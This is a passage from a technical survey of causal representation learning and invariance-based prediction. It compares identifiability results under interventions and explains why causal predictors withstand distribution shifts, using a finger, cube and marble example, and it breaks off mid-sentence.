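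Suppose instead that nobody intervenes on the finger. The change of rank 2 still reveals the arrow, but Squires and colleagues report preliminary computations suggesting that the variables remain ambiguous. They are ambiguous in this example when the noise is Gaussian, because the pair $(Z_1-2Z_2,\ 2Z_1+Z_2)$ fits both datasets as well as $(Z_1,Z_2)$ does. The first variable in the new pair has variance 5 in both datasets. The second equals minus the first plus independent noise of variance 5 in the baseline, and only that noise after the intervention.

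An intervention on the cube can also mislead the learner if it changes only the variance of the cube's own noise. In that case, $b_2$ keeps its direction and the inverse covariance changes by a matrix of rank 1, so the learner would treat the cube as a variable without parents and recover $Z_2-Z_1$ instead of $Z_2$. Squires and colleagues therefore require each soft intervention on a variable with parents to change more than its noise variance. Even then, soft interventions determine only which variables are ancestors of which others, and each recovered variable may still be mixed with its ancestors.

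All of this uses only variances and covariances, so there must be at least as many sensors as latent variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) removes that limit by using cumulants, which extend variances and covariances to higher powers. Cumulants above order two are zero for Gaussian variables, so this works only if the noise is not Gaussian. One hard intervention per latent variable is again sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

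### A camera in place of linear sensors

With nonlinear mixing, the covariances of the pixels no longer have these ranks, but the density ratio is still available. In the example its logarithm is

$$\tfrac38z_1^2+\text{constant}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12z_1^2-z_1z_2$$

for the interventions on the finger and the cube. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, keep the latent variables linear and Gaussian but allow any smooth one-to-one mixing function. The log ratio is then always a quadratic function of the latent variables, with a coefficient matrix of rank 1 or 2 (apart from linear terms, if the intervention also shifts a mean).

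A camera distorts these quadratic functions, but the sets of photographs with equal ratios stay the same. For the finger intervention, each set contains all the photographs in which the finger is equally far from the origin, wherever the cube is. Buchholz and colleagues work through the graph from causes to effects and show that only a linear transition can match all such sets at once. This reduces the problem to the linear case, where the theorem of Squires and colleagues completes the proof. With a known baseline and a hard intervention on every variable, the data determine the variables up to order and scale, along with the graph and the targets. Soft interventions again determine only the ancestor order.

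Their counterexamples show how much depends on the assumptions:

- If every intervention is on a variable with parents and changes only its noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data.
- Holding a variable at a constant value is not enough, though it is with linear mixing. The clamped photographs fill only a thin slice of the latent space, so the density ratio doesn't exist.
- The result fails if the noise can have any distribution.

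To apply the theorem, Buchholz and colleagues train a neural network to tell baseline data from interventional data. An ideal classifier computes the log density ratio, so they give the network's last layer the quadratic form that the theory predicts and read the latent variables off the layer before it. In their 2023 tests, this worked well when interventions shifted the mean of the target. On a linear mixture without mean shifts, the nonlinear network's output had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the true variables. The variables were still identifiable, but training often got stuck in a poor solution. More recently, *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* reported better estimates than its baselines in an easier setting, where the mixing is linear and the graph and intervention targets are known.

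### Polynomial mixing and the range of a variable

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the mixing function is a polynomial of known degree and assumes almost nothing about the latent distribution. Suppose there is one latent variable, the polynomials have degree 2, and two models with latents $z$ and $\hat z$ fit the same data. If there are enough measurements, $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ must both be polynomials of degree at most 2 in $z$. But if $\hat z$ contained a $z^2$ term, $\hat z^2$ would contain $z^4$, so $\hat z$ can only be a rescaled and shifted copy of $z$. With several latent variables, the same reasoning shows that $\hat z$ is an affine function of $z$.

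"Enough measurements" means at least as many as the polynomial has terms, which is 10 for a quadratic in three variables and 286 for a cubic in ten. Ahuja and colleagues tested cubics in ten variables with only 200 measurements, fewer than the condition requires, and still reached average correlations of 0.97 or higher with the true variables. This suggests the condition is stricter than necessary.

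Clamping the latent variables one at a time then removes the affine mixing. Suppose the learner has recovered $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$, where $z_1$ is the position of the finger and $z_2$ that of the cube, and the finger is then fixed at an unknown position. The cube still moves, so the only linear combinations of the two recovered quantities that stay constant are multiples of their sum, $2z_1$. Clamping each variable once therefore identifies them all up to order, scale and a shift. The argument uses no noise model and would even work if the latent variables affected each other in a cycle.

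Soft interventions can identify variables as well as hard ones if the variables have limited ranges. Suppose the cube normally ends up within 10 centimetres of the finger, and a looser contact lets it end up anywhere on the table, though it still tends to be near the finger. The possible pairs of positions then fill a rectangle. Replacing $z_2$ by $z_2+cz_1$ would shear the rectangle into a parallelogram, so a learner that requires a rectangle can reject the mixture. This is consistent with the proof by Jin and Syrgkanis that soft interventions leave some mixing with parents, because the rectangle argument needs bounded ranges, which many distributions lack. Gaussian positions, for example, can take any value in every environment, so shearing doesn't change the set of possible pairs.

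If the mixing function is smooth but not a polynomial, Ahuja and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, and their proof requires interventions that fix each hidden variable at many different values. In their experiment on images of two balls whose coordinates had linear causal links, the average correlation between the recovered and true coordinates rose from 0.43 with one fixed value per coordinate to 0.86 with seven, and nine gave no further improvement.

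### Score differences

The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density. The difference between the scores of two environments is therefore the gradient of the log density ratio, and only its entries for the changed variable and that variable's parents can be nonzero. The difference is $(\tfrac34z_1,\ 0)$ for the finger intervention and $(z_1-z_2,\ -z_1)$ for the cube intervention. Together these have three nonzero entries, compared with four in the coordinates $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$.

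*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a method for linear mixing. The method searches for coordinates in which the scores vary as little as possible between environments, and the paper proves that every valid solution minimizes this variation. The mechanisms can be nonlinear, for example two-layer neural networks, so the method extends the linear result in a different direction from Buchholz and colleagues.

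Having few nonzero entries does not determine the coordinates uniquely, because $z_1$ and $z_2+cz_1$ also give three nonzero entries for any $c$. When the interventions are hard, Varici and colleagues use an additional hypothesis test to remove such mixtures and recover the linear map up to scale.

### Two hard interventions per variable

Von Kügelgen and colleagues restrict neither the mechanisms nor the mixing function beyond smoothness and invertibility. They compare two hard interventions on the same variable with each other, and not with a baseline. Suppose someone drops the cube around position 0 in one environment and around position 1 in another, each time with normally distributed scatter of variance 1. The finger's mechanism is the same in both and cancels. Neither environment has an arrow into the cube, so its parents drop out as well, and

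$$\log\frac{p^{\text{around }1}(x)}{p^{\text{around }0}(x)}=z_2-\tfrac12.$$

The learner can compute the left side from photographs, and the right side is the cube's position up to a shift, however the camera turns the scene into an image.

In general, two models that fit the same data must agree on

$$r(z_i)=\hat r(\hat z_k),$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the two intervened densities in the true model and $\hat r$ the corresponding ratio in its competitor. Differentiating with respect to any other variable $\hat z_l$ of the competitor gives $r'(z_i)\,\partial z_i/\partial\hat z_l=0$. If $r'$ is never zero, $z_i$ depends on $\hat z_k$ alone. A shift in the mean of a Gaussian meets this condition. Changing only its variance does not, because the ratio is then flat at the centre.

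Two hard interventions on each of $n$ variables, giving $2n$ datasets, thus determine the variables up to order and rescaling. They also determine the graph, provided the latent variables have no accidental independences. The learner must know $n$ and which datasets form a pair. Ng and colleagues prove that, for single-variable interventions, knowing the pairs is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to the order of the variables. In *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) show that two hard interventions per variable allow the same recovery without knowing which datasets form a pair.

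Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one hard intervention per variable is enough to identify two variables, given a baseline and a condition that rules out a coincidence in which a false model attributes the finger's intervention to the cube and the cube's to the finger. Let $r$ be the cube's density after the intervention on it, divided by its density given the finger before that intervention. The condition requires the distribution of $r$ to change when someone intervenes on the finger. They argue that mechanisms chosen independently of one another would almost never violate this condition when the finger affects the cube. They have no such theorem for more variables, but in simulations with three variables and a known causal order, the best-fitting model generally assigned the interventions to the right variables.

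The scale of each variable remains unknown, but the strength of an arrow can be measured without it, by how much the joint distribution changes when the effect receives an independent copy of its cause instead of the cause itself. In the linear finger and cube example with Gaussian noise, this strength is half a bit in every model that fits.

### Soft interventions with several unknown targets

Outside the laboratory, nobody arranges hard interventions one variable at a time. Ng and colleagues list three properties that a realistic theory should have, which they call desiderata:

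1. It does not require hard interventions.
2. It does not require knowledge of the targets, or of which environments share a target.
3. It allows an environment to change one mechanism or several.

Squires and colleagues' theorem for soft interventions has the first two properties but not the third. The nonparametric theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues has none of them.

Several results for linear mixing allow interventions with multiple targets. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) covers interventions that clamp several variables at once. A clamped variable has zero variance, so the method looks for coordinates in which as few variables as possible still vary. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) allows soft interventions and general mechanisms. According to Ng and colleagues, it recovers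 the ancestor order but leaves each variable mixed with its ancestors. Environments with multiple targets can still isolate a single mechanism if their targets overlap in different ways. For example, if one environment changes the finger and another makes the same change but also greases the table, comparing the two isolates the cube's mechanism.

Jin and Syrgkanis show that with linear mechanisms and linear mixing, sufficiently varied environments of this kind determine the whole graph. Each variable may still mix with its surrounding parents, meaning those parents that are also parents of all its children. If a variable has no children, all its parents are surrounding parents. With only a finger and a cube, the learner therefore finds the arrow but not the cube's exact position. They also prove that if each environment changes only one mechanism, the number of soft interventions needed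 for this result grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of variables.

### From second to third derivatives

If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible map, the learner can use the curvature of the log density. When the density is smooth and positive everywhere, two latent variables are independent given all the others exactly when

$$\frac{\partial^2\log p(z)}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}=0.$$

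In 2024 Kun Zhang and colleagues used this to recover a graph that joins every pair of variables for which the derivative is not zero. If there are no accidental independences, this is the moral graph, which is the causal graph with its arrowheads removed and an edge added between any two parents of the same child. It often gives little information about causal direction. If the finger and the tilt of the table both move the cube, the moral graph is a triangle, and each recovered variable may be a mixture of all three.

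Ng and colleagues find the arrows with third derivatives. They assume that each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Suppose $Z_2=Z_1^2+N_2$, with both noises of variance 1. Up to a constant,

$$\log p=-\tfrac12z_1^2-\tfrac12\,(z_2-z_1^2)^2,$$

$$\frac{\partial^2\log p}{\partial z_2^2}=-1,\qquad \frac{\partial^2\log p}{\partial z_1^2}=-1+2z_2-6z_1^2.$$

The second derivative for the effect is constant, so its derivative is zero. It varies for the cause because $z_1$ also appears in the mechanism of $z_2$. A variable without children always has a constant second derivative in this model, and its neighbours in the moral graph are its parents. The learner can find such a variable, record its parents, set it aside and repeat until it has the whole graph. As in the linear case, each variable can remain mixed only with its surrounding parents. An earlier version claimed more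 about this ambiguity than Jin and Syrgkanis had shown, but a revision withdrew the claim.

The price is the number of environments. The theorem has two conditions on how the derivatives vary. The first concerns first and second derivatives and requires at least

$$2n+\text{edges}+1$$

environments, where the edges are those of the moral graph. For the chain finger → cube → marble, that is $6+2+1=9$. The second condition adds third derivatives, and the formula that Ng and colleagues give for both together comes to 14. Paired hard interventions on the same three variables take six.

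The mechanisms also cannot be linear in every environment, because all third derivatives would then be zero. Ng and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a chain in which every mechanism and noise variance takes new random values in each environment, so they almost surely hold. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, by contrast, most mechanisms stay the same. The theorem allows sparse shifts, but the changes across all environments together must still be varied enough.

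### Latent variables with hidden common causes

So far the noise terms have been independent, so no unrecorded factor influences two latent variables at once. Li, Pan and Bareinboim drop this assumption in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*. In their example, the data are recordings of brain activity from epilepsy patients in different hospitals, and the latent variables are sleep, drug treatment and seizures. Sleep affects how the treatment works, and the treatment affects the seizures. Socioeconomic status influences both sleep and treatment but is not one of the model's variables.

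Interventions are less informative when variables share a hidden common cause. Changing one variable's mechanism would otherwise change a single factor of the joint distribution, but with a hidden common cause the factors have to condition on additional variables, and the intervention can also change the factors of other variables that share the cause. More variables then remain in the density ratio between two environments, so comparing the environments separates fewer of them.

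Li, Pan and Bareinboim assume that the learner knows the intervention targets and the causal graph, including which pairs of variables share a hidden cause. They ask only whether the data can separate one chosen variable from another, which is a narrower question than the other theorems address. Suppose that in each of two comparisons, the datasets differ only in how seizures depend on treatment, and that these two differences are sufficiently distinct. The log density ratios then don't involve sleep. Differentiating both with respect to sleep gives two linear equations for how the learned treatment and seizure variables respond to it, whose only solution is that neither responds. Treatment and seizures may still be mixed with each other, which is acceptable to a user who only wants to vary the drug without changing the patient's sleep.

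The algorithm repeats these comparisons for any collection of datasets and returns, for each learned variable, the latent variables it may still depend on. Separation can be one-way, so the learned treatment variable may not depend on sleep even though the learned sleep variable still depends on treatment. The algorithm takes the graph as an input, so it does not discover any arrows.

### The results compared

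The table uses $n$ for the number of latent variables and counts the baseline as an environment. "Smooth" mixing means any smooth invertible function.

| Result | Latent model | Mixing | Interventions | Environments | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One hard per variable, targets unknown | $n+1$ | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per variable, targets unknown | $n+1$ | Ancestor order; variables mixed with ancestors |
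| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Smooth | One hard per variable, targets unknown | $n+1$ | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Almost any | Polynomial | One clamp per variable | $n+1$ | Variables up to order, scale and shift |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any without accidental independences | Smooth | Two hard per variable, pairs known | $2n$ | Variables up to order and rescaling; graph |
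| Varıcı and colleagues | General | General | Two hard per variable, pairs unknown | $2n$ plus a baseline | Variables up to order and rescaling; graph |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear | Soft, several unknown targets | Order $n^2$ in the worst case if each changes one mechanism | Graph; variables mixed with surrounding parents |
| Kun Zhang and colleagues | General | Smooth | Soft, several unknown targets | $2n+\text{edges}+1$ | Moral graph; variables mixed with certain neighbours |
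| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | Smooth | Soft, several unknown targets | 14 for a chain of three | Graph; variables mixed with surrounding parents |
| Li, Pan and Bareinboim | Any, with hidden common causes; graph known | Smooth | Any combination, targets known | Depends on the graph | Which variables the data can separate from which |

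## Why predictors built on causes withstand some distribution shifts

Suppose a screen hides the cube, and the robot has to infer the cube's position from the finger that pushes it and the marble it strikes. Assume for now that the robot can measure the finger and the marble directly. Under familiar conditions, the best predictor uses both. But the marble helps only while it responds to the cube in the usual way, and someone could change that by holding the marble still. The finger would still affect the cube in the same way.

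### The minimax argument

The target $Y$ has the structural equation $Y=f(\mathrm{pa},U)$, where $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for its direct causes and the noise $U$ is independent of them. An intervention on other variables replaces their equations but doesn't change $f$ or the distribution of $U$, and $U$ stays independent of the causes because they lie upstream of $Y$. The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes therefore stays the same. This holds for both hard and soft interventions, but not for a change to $Y$'s own mechanism, such as greasing the table under the cube.

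To get from this invariance to a guarantee, suppose the noise is additive, so that $Y=m(\mathrm{pa})+U$, where $U$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

1. The causal predictor $m(\mathrm{pa})$ misses by exactly $U$. Its mean squared error is therefore $\sigma^2$ after every intervention on other variables.
2. Take any other predictor $h$, which may use every variable except $Y$. Consider an intervention that gives all the effects of $Y$ random values unrelated to $Y$. Now $U$ is independent of everything $h$ uses, so
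$$\mathbb E[(Y-h)^2]=\sigma^2+\mathbb E[(m-h)^2]\ \ge\ \sigma^2.$$
3. The worst-case error of $h$ is thus at least $\sigma^2$, which the causal predictor never exceeds.

The causal predictor minimises worst-case risk if interventions on variables other than $Y$ are unrestricted. The proof needs only one intervention that stops $Y$ from influencing the variables it normally affects.

### Strong shifts and mild ones

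Let $Z_1$ be the finger, $Y$ the cube and $Z_2$ the marble, with

$$Y=Z_1+N,\qquad Z_2=Y+M,$$

where $Z_1$, $N$ and $M$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The best predictor from the finger alone is $Z_1$, which misses by $N$ and has a squared error of 1. The best predictor from both is $(Z_1+Z_2)/2$, which misses by $(N-M)/2$ and has an error of 0.5. The table adds the best predictor from the marble alone, $\tfrac23Z_2$, and a cautious one that gives the marble less weight.

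| Conditions | Finger alone | Finger and marble | Marble alone | $\tfrac34Z_1+\tfrac14Z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Variance of $M$ rises to 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| Someone fixes the marble at 4 | 1 | 5.25 | 9.11 | 2.06 |
| Variance of $Z_1$ rises to 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.63 |

Holding the marble at 4 ruins every predictor that uses it. But if the marble only becomes noisier, the predictor that uses both variables remains more accurate than the causal one until the variance of $M$ reaches 3. The causal predictor is less accurate in ordinary conditions but withstands strong shifts, so it is the worse choice if strong shifts never occur.

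The last row shows that a predictor can also use an effect safely if the shift doesn't change anything the prediction depends on. The best prediction from the finger and the marble depends on how the finger moves the cube and how the cube moves the marble, and neither changes when the finger moves more widely. The marble-only predictor also depends on how widely the cube moves, which does change, so it performs worse.

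If we know a limit on the shift, we can do better than the causal predictor. Suppose $M$ may change its mean and variance, but its mean square never exceeds $k$. The smallest worst-case error among linear predictors is then $k/(1+k)$, which the learner achieves by giving the marble a weight of $1/(1+k)$ and the finger the rest. For $k=1$ this is the ordinary best predictor. As $k$ grows it approaches the causal one, but for any finite $k$ its worst-case error is below the causal predictor's error of 1. If the assumed limit is wrong and the mean square of $M$ exceeds $2k+1$, this predictor does worse than the causal one.

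Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove a general version of this. A predictor that is optimal for an assumed set of interventions is at least as good as the causal function in the worst case over any smaller set, but it can be worse than the causal function if the true set contains interventions the learner didn't allow for.

### Anchor regression

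Anchor regression is a linear method for shifts of limited strength. It requires an exogenous variable $A$, one that the learner records in training and that nothing else in the model causes. The tilt of the table could play this role if it makes the marble roll. For a linear predictor $b^\top X$, split the error $Y-b^\top X$ into a part $c_bA$ that $A$ predicts linearly and a remainder that is independent of $A$. The method minimises

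$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(c_bA)^2\big].$$

When $A$ is a single number with mean zero, multiplying its mean square by $1+\lambda$ also multiplies the first part of the squared error by $1+\lambda$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The extra term adds this increase, so the objective equals the error under the strongest allowed shift.

Suppose the marble's noise $M$ consists of the tilt and an independent disturbance, each with variance ½. With $\lambda=4$, the method guards against tilts with a variance of up to 2.5, so the total variance of $M$ is at most 3. The method reduces the marble's weight from ½ to ¼ and guarantees an error of at most 0.75 under these tilts. With $\lambda=0$, the method is ordinary regression.

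Econometricians already had estimators of this kind, called K-class estimators, which minimise a combination of the ordinary squared error and the part of the error that the exogenous variables $A$ predict. Jakobsen (2021) proves in *Causality and Generalizability* that they too are robust to bounded interventions on those variables. The guarantee covers only shifts that act through $A$, so if only the tilt varies in the training data, it does not cover someone picking up the marble.

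### Hidden common causes

The minimax argument assumed that $Y$'s noise is independent of its causes. That fails if jolts $H$, which nobody records, move both the finger and the cube. Let

$$X=H+E,\qquad Y=X+H,$$

where $X$ is the finger, and $H$ and $E$ are independent with variance 1. The causal function is $f(x)=x$, with an error of 1, but the regression line has slope 1.5 and an error of only 0.5, because the finger's position also carries information about the jolt. If someone now places the finger at random, with the same variance as before but regardless of the jolts, the regression's error rises to 1.5 while that of the causal function stays at 1. If someone instead adds a constant $\delta$ to the finger's position, the jolts still affect it as before, and the regression's error is $0.5+\delta^2/4$. It then has the smaller error as long as $\delta$ is below about 1.4.

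Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention "confounding-removing" if it makes $X$ independent of $H$, as random placement does. They prove that the causal function minimises worst-case risk whenever at least one possible intervention is confounding-removing. If all the possible interventions preserve the influence of $H$, as adding a constant does, some other function is usually better.

If all the variables are Gaussian, the learner can't identify the right function from the training data alone. The model above gives the same data as a model without jolts, in which $Y=1.5X$ plus independent noise of variance 0.5. When the finger is placed at random, the best slope is 1 in the model with jolts and 1.5 in the model without them, so no predictor is best in both.

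This motivates their definition of distribution generalisation. The training distribution and the model class allow generalisation to a set of interventions if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some single predictor comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case risk in *every* model that fits the training distribution. It resembles identifiability, except that the competing models may disagree about anything that doesn't affect the choice of predictor. The following conditions are sufficient:

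- The training data determine the causal function $f$ wherever $X$ takes values in training.
- The interventions on $X$ all preserve the influence of $H$, or at least one of them removes it.
- If interventions can take $X$ outside its training support, any two candidate functions that agree on the support also agree outside it. Linear functions meet this condition if the support is large enough.
- If the interventions act on an exogenous variable instead of $X$, the data also determine how that variable affects $X$.

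An instrument, which is an exogenous variable that moves the finger and affects the cube only through the finger, can provide what the first condition requires. In the linear example, dividing the instrument's covariance with $Y$ by its covariance with $X$ gives the causal slope of 1. The conditions are not all necessary, since anchor regression works in some linear settings where the data do not determine $f$.

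If $f$ can be any continuous function, generalisation is impossible when interventions take $X$ outside the training support, even if the data determine $f$ perfectly on that support. This is because two continuous functions can agree on the support and differ by any amount outside it. For any predictor and any number $c$, some model fits the training data and gives that predictor a worst-case risk at least $c$ above the best achievable. Causal knowledge doesn't help here, because a learner may have learned that the finger moves the cube but not what happens at speeds absent from the training data.

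A limit on the slope of $f$ gives a weaker guarantee. If the slope never exceeds $K$, no intervention takes $X$ further than $\delta$ from the support, and at least one intervention removes the confounding, then using $f$ as learned on the support costs at most

$$4\delta^2K^2+4\delta K\sqrt{v}$$

in additional worst-case risk, where $v$ is the variance of the part of $Y$ that $f$ leaves unexplained. With $K=1$, $v=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is 0.44.

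### Searching for invariance

The learner usually doesn't know which variables cause $Y$. Invariant causal prediction (Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, 2016) looks for them by comparing environments. It tests, for each subset of the measured variables, whether the distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same in every environment, and keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. If no environment changes $Y$'s own mechanism and there are no hidden common causes, the set of true causes passes, so every variable the method returns is a cause, apart from testing errors.

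The method may return too few causes. If the environments differ both in how widely the finger moves and in how the marble responds, only the finger passes, and the method returns the right answer. If the environments differ only in the marble's response, the cube's distribution never changes, so the empty subset passes too and the method returns nothing.

Testing subsets of the inputs is of little use when the inputs are pixels. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns the most accurate representation of the input for which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. With few environments, however, this representation can depend on effects of the target.

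In one example, the cube strikes two marbles, and each ends up at the cube's position plus noise. The noise variances are 1 and 2 in one environment, and 2 and 1 in the other. The average of the two marble positions therefore equals the cube's position plus noise of variance ¾ in both environments. Combining this average with the finger gives an invariant predictor with an error of 0.43, so the method selects it over the causal predictor, whose error is 1. In a new environment where both noise variances are 10, the selected predictor's error rises to 1.82. A third training environment with variances 1 and 1 would have shown that this predictor is not invariant.

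*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) among papers showing that invariant risk minimization has no significant advantage over ordinary training when there are few training environments, or when the invariant features already contain everything the input reveals about the target.

In practice, people train a weaker version of invariant risk minimization, which checks only whether a linear predictor on top of the representation is optimal. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this check can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems modelled on the method's motivating examples, and that the resulting predictor can generalise worse than one trained in the ordinary way. These failures occur even with unlimited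 data, and small samples make them worse.

### Two auxiliary environments

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a baseline and two auxiliary environments can determine the whole causal graph, however many variables it has. The learner must measure the causal variables directly, and the variables must have no hidden common causes. The mechanisms can be nonlinear but must be the same in every environment, and the map from noises to variables must be invertible. Only the noise distributions change between environments, and they must change for every variable.

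The proof uses scores, the gradients of the log density. For each variable, it divides the score difference between the baseline and one auxiliary environment by the score difference between the baseline and the other. If the variable has no effects, the contribution of its unknown mechanism appears in both differences and cancels. The ratio then depends only on that variable's own noise, so it is independent of all other variables. If the variable has effects, the noise of those effects generally enters the ratio too. The learner can therefore find a variable without effects, set it aside, and repeat.

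In simulations with three environments of 3,000 observations each, the recovered causal order was wrong about roughly 10% of the arrows for three variables and 30% for twenty. Methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order. Montagna and Locatello present their algorithm as a check on the theory and tested it only on synthetic data.

The theorem does not directly supply an invariant predictor, because it requires the target's own noise to shift, which invariant causal prediction forbids. If the mean of that noise shifts, even the best prediction from the true causes is off by the same amount. The theorem also doesn't cover camera images, because its proof relies on each measured variable being a function of its own noise and its causes, whereas a pixel can depend on everything in the scene.

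### Different graphs require different invariances

So far the invariant quantity has been the distribution of the target given some features. If the features are effects of the target, a learner should instead look for features whose distribution *given the target* stays the same. Predicting altitude from temperature at the Austrian and Swiss weather stations is an example, since altitude affects temperature.

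*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three graphs, each with its own condition on the learned features, and illustrates the graphs with data from several hospitals.

| Graph | What must not vary between environments | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| The target causes the features | The features, given the target | Symptoms of a disease |
| The features cause the target, and a hidden factor affects the features | The target, given the features | Biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis |
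| The features cause the target, and a hidden factor affects the target and other measurements | The distribution of the features | Vital signs that respond to the disease and to its unrecorded severity |

Imposing the wrong invariance condition removes useful information. Suppose a learner must predict temperature from altitude in two countries, using only features that have the same distribution in both. Altitude has a different distribution in each country, so the learner would have to discard the information it needs.

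Behnam and Wang therefore use the data to choose among the three conditions. They train one representation and measure how strongly it violates each condition, using a kernel statistic that is zero only under independence. The training loss is the error in the worst environment plus a penalty close to the smallest of the three violations. The idea is that an accurate representation can satisfy the condition implied by the true graph but not the other two. The loss must include the error because a representation that ignores its input can satisfy an independence condition trivially.

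On synthetic data with 5,000 samples, Behnam and Wang's method picked the right graph in at least 95% of runs. On five benchmarks built from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs. The evidence on image data is much weaker. In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of images in the two training environments, but for only 10% in the test environment. The method scored 45.2%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing but above ordinary training (27.2%) and invariant risk minimisation (21.3%). Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of the penalty using accuracy on the test environment.

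A method that always imposes the condition for the correct graph scored 10.3%, almost exactly what a predictor using only colour would score. Imposing the right invariance condition is evidently not enough if training doesn't find a solution that satisfies it. A representation of digit shape satisfies all three conditions in this test, because the environments contain the same mix of digits and differ only in colour. Invariant risk minimisation must therefore have failed here for some reason other than a conflict between the conditions.

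They also applied the method to PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The method selected different graphs depending on which three styles it was trained on. Statistical tests rejected all three conditions every time, so all three graphs describe the data incorrectly, and the selected one is at best the closest.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong and colleagues ask what conditions a predictor must satisfy to be optimal in every environment, including unseen ones. In their model, a latent factor $z_c$ causes the label, another factor $z_e$ only correlates with it, and the two together produce the image. They assume that the training environments together cover all values of $z_c$, and that two values of $z_c$ with different label probabilities never produce the same image.

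The predictor must be optimal in every training environment, and its representation must keep all the information that the image contains about the invariant features. The representation may also contain other information. Vuong and colleagues prove that some classifier on top of a representation is optimal everywhere if and only if the representation keeps all the information about the invariant features.

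Optimality in training becomes sufficient if any one of three further conditions holds:

- The representation depends only on the invariant features.
- The training environments cover every combination of $z_c$ and $z_e$.
- The predictor is also optimal on every transformed version of the training data that leaves the invariant features alone.

With a handful of environments, nobody can check these further conditions. Most methods therefore add a penalty that encourages one of them, but the penalty can break a necessary condition. Suppose 20% of patients are ill in one hospital and 80% in another, and a method forces the features to have the same distribution in both. Any classifier using these features then reports illness equally often in both hospitals, so its error rates in the two hospitals add up to at least 60%. Other penalties compress the representation. When Vuong and colleagues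 raised the strength of such a penalty from 1 to 100 on PACS, accuracy on unseen sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on unseen photographs barely changed.

The analysis does not cover effects of the label, because its model contains none. In that model, once $z_c$ is known, the rest of the image gives no more information about the label. In a scene with a finger, a cube and a marble, where the marble is an effect of the label, no predictor is optimal in every environment, because the best weight for the marble depends on how noisy it is. The learner then has to accept a compromise, such as the minimax predictor.

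### What the learner must recover when the causes are hidden

Now suppose the robot has only photographs of the finger and the marble, and has recovered latent variables from them up to some ambiguity. Which ambiguities still allow it to learn the causal predictor?

It doesn't matter if the variables are recovered in a different order or individually rescaled, because the learner fits the predictor to the recovered variables anyway. Recovering the variables only in blocks is also enough if one block contains all the causes of the target and none of its effects, which rules out a block containing both the finger and the marble. Mixing variables within a suitable block only changes the form of the function the learner has to fit.

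Recovering the variables only up to affine mixing is not enough by itself. If the recovered variables are $Z_1+Z_2$ and $Z_1-Z_2$, both contain the marble, $Z_2$, so dropping either one doesn't remove it. The finger, $Z_1$, is half their sum, but nothing in a single training environment singles out that combination. Ordinary regression finds $(Z_1+Z_2)/2$ instead, which has half the error of the finger alone in training but fails when someone holds the marble. Separating causes from effects requires at least block recovery, or further environments in which to identify the invariant combination.

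A recovered variable can be mixed with its ancestors and still be useful for prediction, because a recovered cause of $Y$ then contains only that cause and variables upstream of it, none of which is an effect of $Y$. But the learner should use all the recovered ancestors of $Y$, not just its direct causes. Suppose the robot's arm moves the finger, and the recovered finger variable is the finger position plus the square of the arm position. The relation between this variable and the cube changes when the arm starts to move differently. If the learner also has the arm position, it can subtract the square, and the relation is stable again. The learner can't make this correction under a result that allows a variable to be mixed with its effects.

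*Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) connects block recovery to an explicit error bound. In its model, a semantic factor $s$, such as an object's shape, causes the label. A variation factor $v$, such as the background, correlates with $s$ but does not affect the label. The image is an invertible function of $s$ and $v$, plus noise. Only the joint distribution of $s$ and $v$ changes across environments.

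If a model of this form perfectly fits a single labelled training environment, it provably recovers the semantic factor $s$ as a block, without any of $v$, such as the background, mixed in. This requires that the noise be very small or of a suitable type, such as Gaussian, and that $s$ not determine $v$. For example, if every desk stood in an office and every bed in a bedroom, the labels could refer to the furniture or to the room. When the correlation is imperfect, a model that mixes the background into its semantic factor predicts the labels less well.

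For small noise, the mean squared difference between the learned prediction and the best possible one in the new environment is then at most about

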